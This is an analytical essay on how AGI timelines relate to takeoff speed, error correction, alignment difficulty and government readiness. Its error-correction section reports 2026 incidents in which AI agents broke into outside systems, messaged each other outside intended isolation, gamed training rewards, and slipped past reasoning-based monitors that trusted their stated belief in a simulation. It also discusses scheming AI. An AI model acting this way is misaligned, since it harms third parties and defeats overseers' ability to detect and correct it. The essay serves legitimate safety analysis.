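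The AI Futures Project's August 2026 model update doesn't settle this question. The model now simulates the leading company's training run, because a company must train a new AI before it benefits from better software. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Other evidence points to faster takeoffs. Because of an evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland now estimates that AI's research taste improves about a tenth faster than he had thought. Brendan Halstead, who contributed forecasts for the first time, reported that in preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. He took this as a reason to expect full automation of coding sooner, so the same result supports both shorter timelines and a faster takeoff.

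Halstead also adjusted the length of takeoff himself, measuring it from full coding automation to AI that matches the top experts at nearly everything. In a quarter of the simulated runs, he set a minimum of six months to allow for steps that nobody can speed up. In most runs, he also set a maximum of between two and ten years, partly because AI might automate chip production. The update's forecasts exclude deliberate slowdowns, so they leave out a case in which chips might pile up unused.

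The table shows how different causes of a late AGI affect takeoff.

| Why AGI is late | Takeoff compared with an early AGI |
|---|---|
| It needs much more computing power | Usually slower, because the gap is wider and computing power may be growing more slowly |
| Weaker AI speeds up research only just before AGI | Faster, because little work is left by the time AI can help |
| An idea is missing while chips accumulate | Faster, because AGI can use the accumulated chips |
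| All work stops, including chip-making | The same |
| "AGI" means a more capable system | Shorter, but only because the clock starts later |

For someone unsure whether a late AGI would be due to computing needs or a missing idea, the link between short timelines and a fast takeoff depends on how likely each cause is. Suppose there is a 70% chance that takeoff lasts less than three years if AGI comes early, which is Davidson's figure for an AGI that needs relatively little computing. Suppose also, for illustration, that the chance is 40% if AGI is late because it needs much more computing, and 90% if it is late because an idea is missing. Someone who thinks a late AGI would have a 20% chance of being due to a missing idea, and an 80% chance of being due to computing needs, should put the chance of a fast takeoff at 50% if AGI is late, 20 points lower than if it is early. The link disappears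 if the chance of a missing idea is 60%, and reverses if it is higher.

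## Does a fast takeoff leave less chance to correct errors?

People who expect a fast takeoff usually think it makes catastrophe more likely, because developers would have less time to find and fix faults in their systems. To correct a fault, someone has to notice it, work out its cause, devise a fix, and apply it to every affected system. If the fault remains, they have to start again, and a shorter takeoff leaves time for fewer attempts.

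### Twelve cycles or two

Suppose takeoff runs from AI that can replace a company's programmers to AI that people could no longer correct if it went wrong. Suppose also that one cycle of correction takes three months and removes a given fault with probability 0.3. A 36-month takeoff then allows 12 cycles and a six-month takeoff allows two. If p is the chance of removing the fault in one cycle:

chance that the fault survives = (1 − p)^(length of takeoff ÷ length of cycle)

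The fault survives the long takeoff with probability 0.7¹², about 1%, and the short one with probability 0.7², or 49%. With ten such faults, the chance that at least one survives is 13% in the long takeoff and over 99% in the short one. Calendar time matters only relative to the length of the cycle, so a 36-month takeoff with an 18-month cycle is as bad as a six-month takeoff with a three-month cycle, because each allows two cycles.

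### Faults that extra cycles don't remove

Under the formula, each cycle has a 30% chance of removing a fault, however many earlier cycles have failed. But if a fault has survived ten rounds of testing, the tests probably can't detect it. Suppose half of all faults are undetectable, and developers have a 60% chance per cycle of removing each of the others. The first cycle still removes 30% of faults on average. But 58% of faults survive two cycles, and 50% survive 12. The extra 30 months now reduce survival by eight percentage points instead of 48.

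Anthropic found a fault of this kind while investigating a test of its model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had told the model that a hacking exercise was simulated, but during the exercise the model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Its written reasoning repeatedly stated that none of this was real. Anthropic later checked whether its new monitors for reckless behaviour, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have caught the incident. They would have missed it because they too treated the exercise as simulated, based on that reasoning. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. One method can therefore miss a fault that another easily detects, and extra time helps if developers use it to invent the second method.

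Other faults appear only once a system is capable enough. A model that can't break into anything gives little evidence about what it would do if it could. Cycles completed before such a fault appears don't help, so developers have only the time between its appearance and when correction becomes impossible. If the fault appears in the last sixth of takeoff, they have six months to correct it in the long takeoff and one month in the short one. If the advance that produces the fault also lets the system resist correction, they have no time in either takeoff.

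The table applies these assumptions to the example. The last row shows the case where AI does most of the correcting in the fast takeoff and cuts the cycle to two weeks.

| Assumption about the fault | Survives a 36-month takeoff | Survives a 6-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each cycle removes it with probability 0.3 | 1% | 49% |
| Half of faults are undetectable, half have a 0.6 chance of removal | 50% | 58% |
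| It appears in the last sixth of takeoff | 49% | 100% |
| Nobody can correct it once it appears | 100% | 100% |
| AI shortens the cycle to two weeks in the fast takeoff | 1% | 1% |

### When AI does the correcting

The case in the last row is plausible because AI that speeds up research in general should also speed up research on faults. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, took at most 48 hours to find methods that reduced known alignment failures. If AI sped up all four steps of correction as much as everything else, a fast takeoff would contain as many correction cycles as a slow one.

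But the four steps won't speed up equally. Suppose that, in a 13-week cycle, noticing the fault takes four weeks and each of the other steps takes three. If AI makes diagnosis and repair ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the other two steps, the cycle still takes 7.6 weeks. A six-month takeoff then allows three cycles instead of two, and the fault survives 34% of the time instead of 49%.

The agents had benchmarks to work from, but Anthropic points out that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark, and somebody would have to notice those first. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. If they don't, developers would have to remove the same fault more than once.

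Faster development can also produce faults faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments (the tasks a model practises on) faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers had to judge each environment that the automated checks flagged, and flawed ones began to arrive faster than the reviewers could handle them. In April Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. Some reviewers had also dismissed real flaws as false alarms.

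### How long correction took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long the cycle currently takes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives dates for an attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and offline during training and testing. One left a message for others on May 12, and by May 26 another had reached the internet. An internal team noticed such behaviour in late May, but its significance wasn't clear to the leaders who handled the security incident that followed.

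The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI blocked one of their routes, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected service and restarted its tests. Agents were online and exchanging messages again by July 8, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. They broke into Hugging Face on July 11. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. An alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation on July 19, and OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion on July 20.

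Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. In late May somebody completed the first of the four steps, but the information did not reach the people who could complete the rest. A quick cycle also helps little if the diagnosis is wrong. The July repair took only about three days, but it dealt with the damaged service and left the agents' behaviour unchanged.

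Another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, this happened on June 18, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10. Based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, about a month before the email, after a review of billions of past runs. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

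Anthropic began searching its own records because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests, with the earliest incident in April. Anthropic started its review and stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified the organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

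In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found some that even that review had missed, including records of a fourth breach from January. The table shows how long each company took to recognise what its models had done.

| Incident | Date | Company recognised it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | Up to 55 days |
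| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | July 24 | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | 6 to 8 months |

These lags probably overstate the usual delay, because companies rarely publish faults they catch within an hour. The lags also reflect how closely companies were looking more than how hard the faults were to find. Once Anthropic looked, it found three breaches in a day.

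Both companies have since tried to shorten this step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. It also believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, though it had improved them with the benefit of hindsight.

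Repair took weeks even when the companies prioritized it. OpenAI paused one form of training for its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run on August 26, more than five weeks after the alert. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still out of use at the end of August. The fastest repair was in February, when Anthropic saw a model in training start to game its rewards. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version with altered environments.

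If monitors found faults within an hour and each repair took six weeks, a six-month takeoff would allow four cycles, and the fault in the example would have a 24% chance of surviving. If finding a fault took about as long as Anthropic took to recognise its April breach, there would be time for at most one cycle, and the fault would have at least a 70% chance of surviving.

A repair can also be partial. In a simulation modelled on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time, and its newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The company couldn't find a single root cause. It thinks better training environments explain the improvement, but it is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour. It had already changed its diagnosis once, having described the breaches in July as closer to operational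 failures than alignment failures, partly because it took the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation at face value.

### A slow takeoff gives everyone more time

If takeoff takes the leading company three years instead of six months, its competitors have longer to catch up, and more organisations end up running dangerous systems. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't make them install a fix, so the last step of the cycle may never finish.

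More developers alone would not cancel the benefit of more cycles unless there were nearly 50 of them. If ten developers each had the fault and each went through 12 independent cycles, the chance that at least one still had it would be 13%, compared with 49% for a single developer with two cycles. But one careless developer would be enough to make the slow takeoff worse than a fast one led by a single careful company. A developer that removes the fault with probability 0.05 per cycle still has it 54% of the time after 12 cycles.

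Some people also argue that a well-aligned AI would have an easier task in a fast takeoff, because it would only have to stop dangerous rivals from being built. In a slow takeoff, it would have to compete with badly aligned systems already in use. This argument assumes that the leading system is well aligned, but a fast takeoff gives its developers fewer chances to make it so.

### The optimists of 2019

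The idea that gradual development lets people correct their mistakes was already central to optimism about AI in 2019, when AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively hopeful about safety: Christiano, Ernest Davis, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Rohin Shah. All of them seemed to expect AI to develop without a sudden jump. Shah's main reason for optimism was that people would probably fix problems as they came up, and Christiano and Gleave gave the same reason. Shah put the chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention at about 90%.

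The interviews can't show that belief in gradual development causes optimism, because AI Impacts chose the five for being optimistic and interviewed no pessimists for comparison. The optimists' argument also requires enough time to correct errors, not just an absence of jumps. A continuous takeoff could last only six months, in which case developers would see faults in weaker systems but have time for only two cycles of correction. In 2018 Christiano himself expected even a "slow" takeoff to take only a few years, and warned that people could easily fail if they hadn't prepared.

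The optimists also assumed that developers would repair faulty systems properly. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, thought that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead expected developers to work around a problem and redeploy the system. Events in 2026 fit both expectations. Anthropic discarded training in February and rebuilt its process in April, before any breach had come to light. OpenAI patched its service in July and restarted the tests within days, without understanding what its agents had been doing.

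The idea that weaker systems give warning has better support. Anthropic's earlier reports had described milder forms of both problems it found in its models, biased reasoning and recklessness, so earlier systems had shown what kind of problem to expect. They had not shown how severe the problems would be, and Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal this either.

### How strong is the link?

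This is one of the best-supported links between beliefs about AI. If correction takes time, a faster takeoff leaves room for less of it, and the 2026 incidents show that correction takes weeks to months even when nobody disputes that the fault is serious. The link disappears only if AI speeds up every step of correction as much as it speeds up takeoff, and it reverses only if careless developers gain more than careful ones from the extra time in a slower takeoff.

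This is harder to turn into a probability of catastrophe, because most surviving faults won't cause one. If a surviving fault led to catastrophe 20% of the time, the 48-point difference in the original example would become a difference in risk of about 10 points. If half of all faults were undetectable, the difference would be less than two points. The link between takeoff speed and risk is therefore strongest for people who mainly fear visible misbehaviour of the kind that occurred in 2026. Someone who expects a deceptive AI to behave well until nobody can stop it has less reason to care how long takeoff lasts, unless they think the extra time would produce a way to detect the deception.

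## Does the arrival date say anything about how hard alignment is?

A person who says that alignment is hard may mean that it needs a great deal of work, or that people won't finish the work in time. The amount of work needed is alignment's intrinsic difficulty, which is the same whatever year AGI arrives. Its practical difficulty is how hard it is to finish that work before AGI arrives, so it depends on the date. If alignment needs ten years of research, people have plenty of time if AGI is 30 years away but no realistic chance of finishing if it is three years away.

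The practical difficulty of alignment is the probability that it needs more years of work than remain before AGI. By this definition, an earlier arrival date raises practical difficulty if beliefs about the work needed stay the same. Whether learning the date should change those beliefs is less obvious. An early date can't make alignment need more work, but it may be evidence about how developers built AGI or how suddenly it came, and the amount of work may depend on those things.

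### A ratio of years

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes measuring difficulty by an "alignment tax". Most people use that phrase for the extra time, money or computing power that a safe system costs compared with an unsafe one that does the same job. The post defines it as a ratio of years:

alignment tax = years to AGI if nobody builds it until they are over 95% confident it is safe ÷ years to AGI on the present course

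A tax of 1 means safety causes no delay. The post's guess is that machine-learning researchers who dismiss the problem would put the tax at about 1, that leading companies would put it at 1.1 to 1.5, and that many people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give substantial credence to 2 or more, with some chance of far more. These numbers are one person's interpretation of what each group has said, not the groups' own estimates.

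The ratio's denominator is a timeline, so the tax mixes the two kinds of difficulty. The table shows the tax if researchers can do all the alignment work while others make AI more capable.

| Alignment work needed | AGI otherwise 5 years away | 10 years away | 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 years | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 years | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Two people who agree that alignment needs ten years of work will report taxes of 2 and 1 if one expects AGI in five years and the other in ten. Someone who thinks the four rows are equally likely should give a 75% chance that AGI arrives before the work is done if AGI is five years away, and a 25% chance if it is 20 years away, even though their view of intrinsic difficulty is the same in both cases.

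The same ambiguity appeared in a forum thread about whether making AI capable is technically easier than aligning it. One participant said that nobody knows, because great scientists misjudged the difficulty of flight and nuclear energy only a few years before others achieved them. Another replied that even people who think alignment might be easy would probably lose their optimism if they knew that AGI was less than two years away. This commenter added that more people are confident that AGI is very close than that anyone will solve alignment soon.

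The reply concerns practical difficulty. The optimists think it may be enough to have AI systems debate each other in front of human judges, with some rudimentary tools for looking inside the models. A two-year deadline leaves them less time to make debate work, but gives them no reason to think it works less well. The commenter's own pessimism came from expecting people to "fumble the ball" even if the technical problem proves surprisingly easy. A survey that asked this person "how hard is alignment?" could easily wrongly record them as a technical pessimist with short timelines.

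### Manheim and Martin on a sudden jump

David Manheim, in *three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed*, set out three points on a spectrum of intrinsic difficulty:

- Alignment by default: ordinary training by reward gives every successful system goals close enough to human values, without special effort.
- Prosaic alignment: researchers can develop methods that work, but developers who neglect them are likely to produce unaligned systems.
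- Provable alignment: nothing short of a proof will do, nobody can currently supply one, and almost all early attempts at AGI are dangerous.

He called this spectrum orthogonal to when takeoff begins and how fast it goes. Sammy Martin, an AI governance researcher, disagreed in the comments. Martin thought that logic or physics probably determines the true difficulty of alignment and speed of takeoff, so only one outcome is really possible. But people don't know which outcome that is, and while they are uncertain, evidence about difficulty can also be evidence about speed, and vice versa.

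His main reason was that pessimism about alignment and belief in fast takeoff share an assumption. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky expect AI's abilities to suddenly start generalising much further than before. They think whatever had kept the system willing to accept correction would then break, and the system would probably begin deceiving its developers at once, leaving them no intermediate phase to learn from. The same jump would make takeoff fast. So the more gradual a person expects progress to be, the more confident they should be in prosaic alignment or in alignment by default.

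A jump could also deprive developers of AI's help with safety work. In a separate discussion, a forum user imagined a smooth handover in which trustworthy AI systems do about three million years of labour each year and spend a fifth of it on making later systems safe. That would provide 100,000 years of safety work in two months. If the abilities needed for such work appear only after the jump, developers get none of it before they need it, which Martin called a chicken-and-egg problem.

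The problem affects the intrinsic difficulty of alignment as well as the time available. Elsewhere, Martin ranks worlds on a scale by the methods that alignment requires. Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise AI, is at level 4, and mechanistic interpretability, which works out what a network is doing internally, is at level 6. Suppose safety requires level 6 research, but level 4 methods are enough to align an AI that can do this research. Martin says the actual difficulty is then 4. If a jump comes before any such AI exists, the difficulty goes back to 6.

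Martin also noticed that people argue from human evolution to both conclusions. Human abilities grew quite suddenly, which suggests that AI's might. Humans then began to ignore the goal that evolution had selected them for (contraception is the usual example), which suggests that a suddenly capable AI would ignore its training. Both arguments rely on the analogy between evolution and AI training, so someone who comes to doubt it should become less confident of both conclusions.

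Manheim answered that Martin was combining how hard alignment is with how long people have, and he offered counterexamples to the claim that an early AGI means a fast takeoff. Progress might stay fast until machines free people from nearly all work, then stall and resume only after another AI winter (a period of little funding or progress). The approach that ended the winter could bring a slow or a fast takeoff. Or progress might become very slow because of the cost of computing, and the first AGI might then improve itself almost immediately or very slowly.

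These cases show that the combinations are possible, but the correlation could still be strong. They also concern only Martin's step from the date to the speed of takeoff, where the direction does depend on why AGI arrives when it does. They don't affect his other step. Manheim accepted Martin's account of why Yudkowsky distrusts prosaic alignment, and added only that Yudkowsky's pessimism about governance has mostly separate grounds.

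Martin conceded that he wasn't sure how close the correlation is. He also thought a person could believe in a jump and still expect prosaic methods to work, if AI becomes good enough to help with alignment research beforehand. Manheim wasn't sure that this combination is coherent, but his doubt strengthens Martin's case. If a jump is incompatible with prosaic alignment, then believing in a jump entails giving up on prosaic methods, which is a stronger link than the correlation Manheim set out to deny.

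### A jump is not the same as a fast takeoff

Martin's argument depends on a discontinuity, and a takeoff can finish in six months without one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that safety work will probably rely on using each generation of models to align the next, such as using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This is more likely to work if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. People who expect AI to improve quickly and smoothly should expect less time for each step, but Martin's argument gives them no reason to think the steps are harder. In *thomas larsen s shortform*, Thomas Larsen dislikes the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff partly because they make it so easy to smuggle in other correlations, such as the idea that a slow takeoff makes alignment much easier.

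Small steps can still introduce new problems. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 and allegedly drove it into a wall because it had no brakes. Earlier steam engines pumped water and did not need brakes.

Suppose the arrival date affects alignment's intrinsic difficulty only by changing the chance of a jump. Say a jump has a 50% chance if AGI comes early and 30% if it comes late, and alignment has an 80% chance of being intrinsically hard with a jump and 40% without one. Alignment then has a 60% chance of being intrinsically hard if AGI comes early and 52% if it comes late. This eight-point difference is the product of the 20-point difference in the chance of a jump and the 40-point difference that a jump makes to the chance that alignment is hard. If a jump were more likely with a late AGI, hard alignment would be more likely with a late AGI too.

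### If AGI comes soon, what will it be made of?

If AGI arrives in the next few years, developers will also almost certainly have built it from language models. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that such systems should be easier to align because they already have human concepts. Forethought's note on short timelines made a similar point, contrasting models trained on human text with systems that learn from scratch by winning strategy games. On this argument, early AGI is evidence that alignment is intrinsically easier, the opposite of what Martin's argument implies.

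Leike's argument depends on language models understanding what people want, and on that understanding making it easier to train them to act accordingly. Some 2026 results support the second part. Anthropic's agents reduced every alignment failure they worked on, and newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to misbehave less in simulations than older ones.

The UK's tests of Astra count against it. The model attacked outside targets far more often when the rules didn't mention internet access than when they prohibited it, so it evidently understood the explicit rule. But a system with a good grasp of human concepts, and an inclination to use it, should realize without being told that attacking strangers' computers is unwelcome. The same goes for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. These models can easily work out what people would want, but that knowledge did not reliably govern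 what they did.

The argument may also weaken as training methods change. Leike is optimistic because models learn first from human text. Developers then train them by reinforcement, and OpenAI saw Astra's control over its written reasoning grow during that stage. The more of a future system's ability comes from reward rather than text, the more it will resemble the game-playing systems that language models were supposed to improve on. An AGI built in 2029 could be developed from today's chatbots but lack much of what made them tractable.

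The encouraging results don't test what happens if AI suddenly generalises further. Somebody who expects present methods to work until then, and then to fail, would have predicted these results too, so they should hardly change their mind. Martin has made the sceptic's complaint that the arguments for expecting oversight to break down, for instance once a system can predict superhumanly well what its overseers will approve, "were theoretical when they were made years ago and they're still theoretical now." That was a fair reason to withhold confidence from the pessimists, though there could not yet be direct evidence for a prediction about systems more capable than any that exist.

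### Byrnes: later, more sudden and harder

Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, pairs the beliefs the other way round. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, and that some later kind of AI will, abruptly and with very bad motives. *Foom & Doom 1* bases this view on the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same six layers, and Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with no further change in brain design. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and researchers have not yet found.

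On this view, companies are using enormous computing power and engineering effort to compensate for the missing core. Once somebody finds it, little of either will be needed. The table compares his expectations with those he attributes to researchers who think language models lead to superintelligence. He estimates that this group is probably more than 95% of the people working on AI safety.

| | Language models all the way | Byrnes |
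|---|---|---|
| Hardware for training | Giant data centres | Something like one gaming graphics card |
| Research between the first impressive results and superintelligence | Millions of person-years, in AI 2027 | Perhaps 0 to 30 person-years |
| Who could build it | About five companies | Tens of thousands of groups and individuals |

The second half of the argument is about motives. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects the new kind of AI to be "egregiously misaligned and scheming" unless someone first makes a conceptual breakthrough. Optimists observe that Claude, Anthropic's model, seems basically nice, and Byrnes grants that this is some evidence, but he thinks it is about the wrong kind of system.

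He gives his date for AGI, "probably 5–25 years" from mid-2025, with little confidence. Many other people's dates overlap with his, but he should draw different conclusions from the date than they do. If he learned that language models would reach AGI in 2028, his picture would be wrong, and he would lose most of his reasons for expecting a sudden takeoff and a scheming machine. News that language models had stalled, which many people would find reassuring, would make him more confident of the dangerous scenario. Someone with these views ought to think alignment is intrinsically harder if AGI comes late.

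He nonetheless feels strongly that it would be better for AGI to come later, other things equal, because researchers are making progress on alignment and are nowhere near ready. These views are consistent because delay gives people longer to find the breakthrough they need, though it doesn't make the later system any easier to align.

Byrnes also shows that someone can accept one of the two uses of evolution that Martin linked without accepting the other. He treats the human case as proof that a sudden jump in ability is possible. But *Foom & Doom 2* lists the evolution analogy among three points on which he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about technical alignment. The other two are the narrowness of the target and the kind of preferences a powerful AI would have.

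### How different would the later system be?

One reply to Byrnes accepts that a new kind of AI may be coming but denies that it must arrive suddenly, because developers could combine it with what they already have. A commenter on *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* points out that human brains learn less by imitation than language models do, and would probably perform better if somebody could modify their algorithm and train it on a vast amount of the best human data. Developers would have a strong commercial reason to try this with a brain-like AI. Takeoff would then be more gradual, and the system might share more of the human concepts Leike was counting on.

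Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* asks how far a new paradigm would have to depart from current AI before existing alignment research stopped applying. It arranges the milestones on the way to language models as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason in writing before they answer in 2024. AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. But the tree doesn't show where AGI will branch off from the line leading to today's chatbots. If it branches off after 2022, most of what researchers have learned about aligning chatbots should carry over. If it branches off around 2010, before anyone trained a large model on human text, Leike's argument wouldn't apply at all, though some tools for examining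 neural networks might still be useful.

The arrival date is also an imperfect guide to what kind of system arrives. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* argues that 10 or 20 years is more than enough time for people to invent, refine and scale up techniques that barely exist today. One reader of Byrnes's first post saw no compelling reason to expect a better paradigm within ten years, because neuroscientists have studied the brain for so long without finding its core algorithm. Another replied that a training run using about as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime now costs about $200,000, so many more people can afford to experiment at that scale. The second reader put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% even if progress with language models fizzles.

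We can use that figure to estimate roughly how much the arrival date should change beliefs about intrinsic difficulty. Suppose someone gives language models a 50% chance of reaching AGI within ten years, and otherwise agrees with the second reader. AGI then has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, and an AGI that arrives by then has a five in six chance of being a language model. Suppose also that language models will never reach AGI if they haven't by then. If alignment has a 40% chance of being hard for a language model and a 70% chance for anything else, the chance that it is hard is 45% if AGI arrives early and 70% if it arrives late, a difference of 25 points.

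Anyone persuaded by the family tree argument might cut the 70% to 50%, because the later system will have a lot in common with present ones. Early arrival is then good news by only eight points, the same size as the opposite effect in the jump example. Someone who takes both arguments seriously could reasonably conclude that the arrival date has no link to alignment's intrinsic difficulty, or a weak one in either direction.

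Practical difficulty does depend on when AGI arrives. In the example with four equally likely amounts of work, the chance of running out of time was 50 percentage points higher with AGI five years away than with AGI 20 years away. For this reason, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, which Martin helped to write, treats timelines and difficulty separately. It suggests that a very short timeline might justify a moratorium to gain time even if alignment is easy or moderately hard.

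## Do forecasts of powerful AI justify pessimism about governments and institutions?

In June 2022 Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He gave a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030 and 40% by 2040, where "singularity" meant something like a world economy that doubles every year or two. In the comments he asked whether any of his disagreements should change if he expected a singularity sooner. Kokotajlo answered that most of them should not, but that if Christiano raised the 15% to 50%, he should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, less effective policy and coordination, and fewer useful warning shots.

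Kokotajlo brought up governments because of the future he thought Christiano expected. In that future, humans are still in charge in 2035. Cheap and impressive AI systems are reshaping the economy and causing minor disasters, but they are not yet good enough at a few key skills to be an existential threat. Policymakers know the arguments about AI risk, there are probably treaties, and alignment research has had 13 more years. Kokotajlo thought that world had a better than even chance of turning out well.

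The officials in this picture are no wiser than those of 2022, but they have had longer to learn and more to learn from. Competence here means how well an institution handles a problem given reasonable time, while readiness means the chance that it will have dealt with the problem when AGI arrives. An early AGI lowers readiness without changing competence. Kokotajlo wrote "competence", but his argument is about readiness. Christiano later clarified his dates in the thread but did not address the point about governments.

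Suppose someone gives governments a 20% chance of being ready if the singularity comes by 2030 and a 50% chance if it comes later. If they raise their probability that it comes by 2030 from 15% to 50%, their overall estimate of readiness falls from 45.5% to 35%. A large change in their timeline has lowered the estimate by about ten points without any change in their opinion of politicians.

### An early date means today's institutions

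If AGI arrives in 2028, most of the people who will have to deal with it are already in office, and most of the relevant laws and companies already exist. President Trump's term runs until January 2029. The European Union's rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts apply only from August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A forecaster with a short timeline can therefore judge governments and institutions as they are now, while one who expects AGI in 2045 has to guess what they will be like.

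Learning that AGI will arrive sooner can make a forecaster more or less pessimistic about whether governments will be ready, depending on their opinion of today's governments. Suppose two forecasters expect AGI in 2045, and both give the governments of that year a 40% chance of being ready. One gives today's governments a 25% chance and the other gives them 55%. If they learn that AGI is coming in 2028, the first becomes 15 points more pessimistic and the second becomes 15 points more optimistic.

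The date AGI arrives would also affect more than government. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, a writer on AI governance listed how the world would probably differ if AGI came before or after 2030. If it came before, he put a 70% chance on national policy having no strong positive effect, because public opinion and legislation take years to shift. But he also expected that one of fewer than 15 companies would build it, that the two most likely companies would be fairly concerned about safety, and that a handful of suppliers would control the chips. If it came after 2030, he expected more companies and some governments to be racing, and China to be more likely to lead. So an early date seemed to favor persuading companies over passing laws.

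Present conditions can also change quickly. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Anyone who had based their expectations for the United States in 2028 on the Congress of summer 2026 would already have had reason to revise them.

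None of this gives people with different timelines a reason to disagree about how well governments work now. If a survey found that people with short timelines had a lower opinion of today's Congress, their timelines could not explain the difference.

### Speed defeats competent institutions too

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2026, more than five years later. Lifland's median forecast is a takeoff lasting one to three years. If a law were proposed in response to something that happened during such a takeoff, and made at the European pace, it could not be enforced until the takeoff was over.

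Governments can use an existing power much faster than they can create a new one. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. A fast takeoff is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that governments will write good new rules in time than to doubt that they will use the rules they have.

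If even a superb government would fail during a six-month takeoff, expecting governments to fail in one is no reason to think they are bad at their jobs. To find out where someone's pessimism comes from, we can ask what they would expect if takeoff lasted 15 years. Someone whose pessimism comes from the speed of takeoff should become much more hopeful, as Kokotajlo did when he imagined 2035. Korzekwa was puzzled by people who would stay pessimistic because they think the relevant institutions can't coordinate however long they have. That view needs support from something other than forecasts about AI.

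### Is everything hard to align?

Korzekwa's broader view, that AI, institutions and civilisations are all hard to align, has some merit. A developer and a legislature both want somebody else to pursue an aim that they can only partly describe, and both tend to reward what they can measure. A model that games its rewards resembles an agency that meets its targets and neglects its purpose. But if this is a general principle and not just a resemblance, the same features should predict trouble in both. For example, both agencies and models should go wrong more often when their results are hard to check.

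Heninger's experience of the pandemic counts against the broadest form of the idea. He was surprised that researchers needed only two days to design a good vaccine, and that public health agencies were so willing to follow political considerations instead of reasoning about probabilities. He had been too pessimistic about the science and not pessimistic enough about the agencies, so no single level of pessimism would have been right for both.

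Someone who holds the narrower view, that agents are hard to align, can reply that the pandemic went as this view predicts. Making a vaccine, which has no aims of its own, was a technical problem, while getting an agency to do the right thing was an alignment problem. The eradication of smallpox is harder for this view to explain. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after a great many institutions had successfully pursued that aim for more than a decade, with support from both the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

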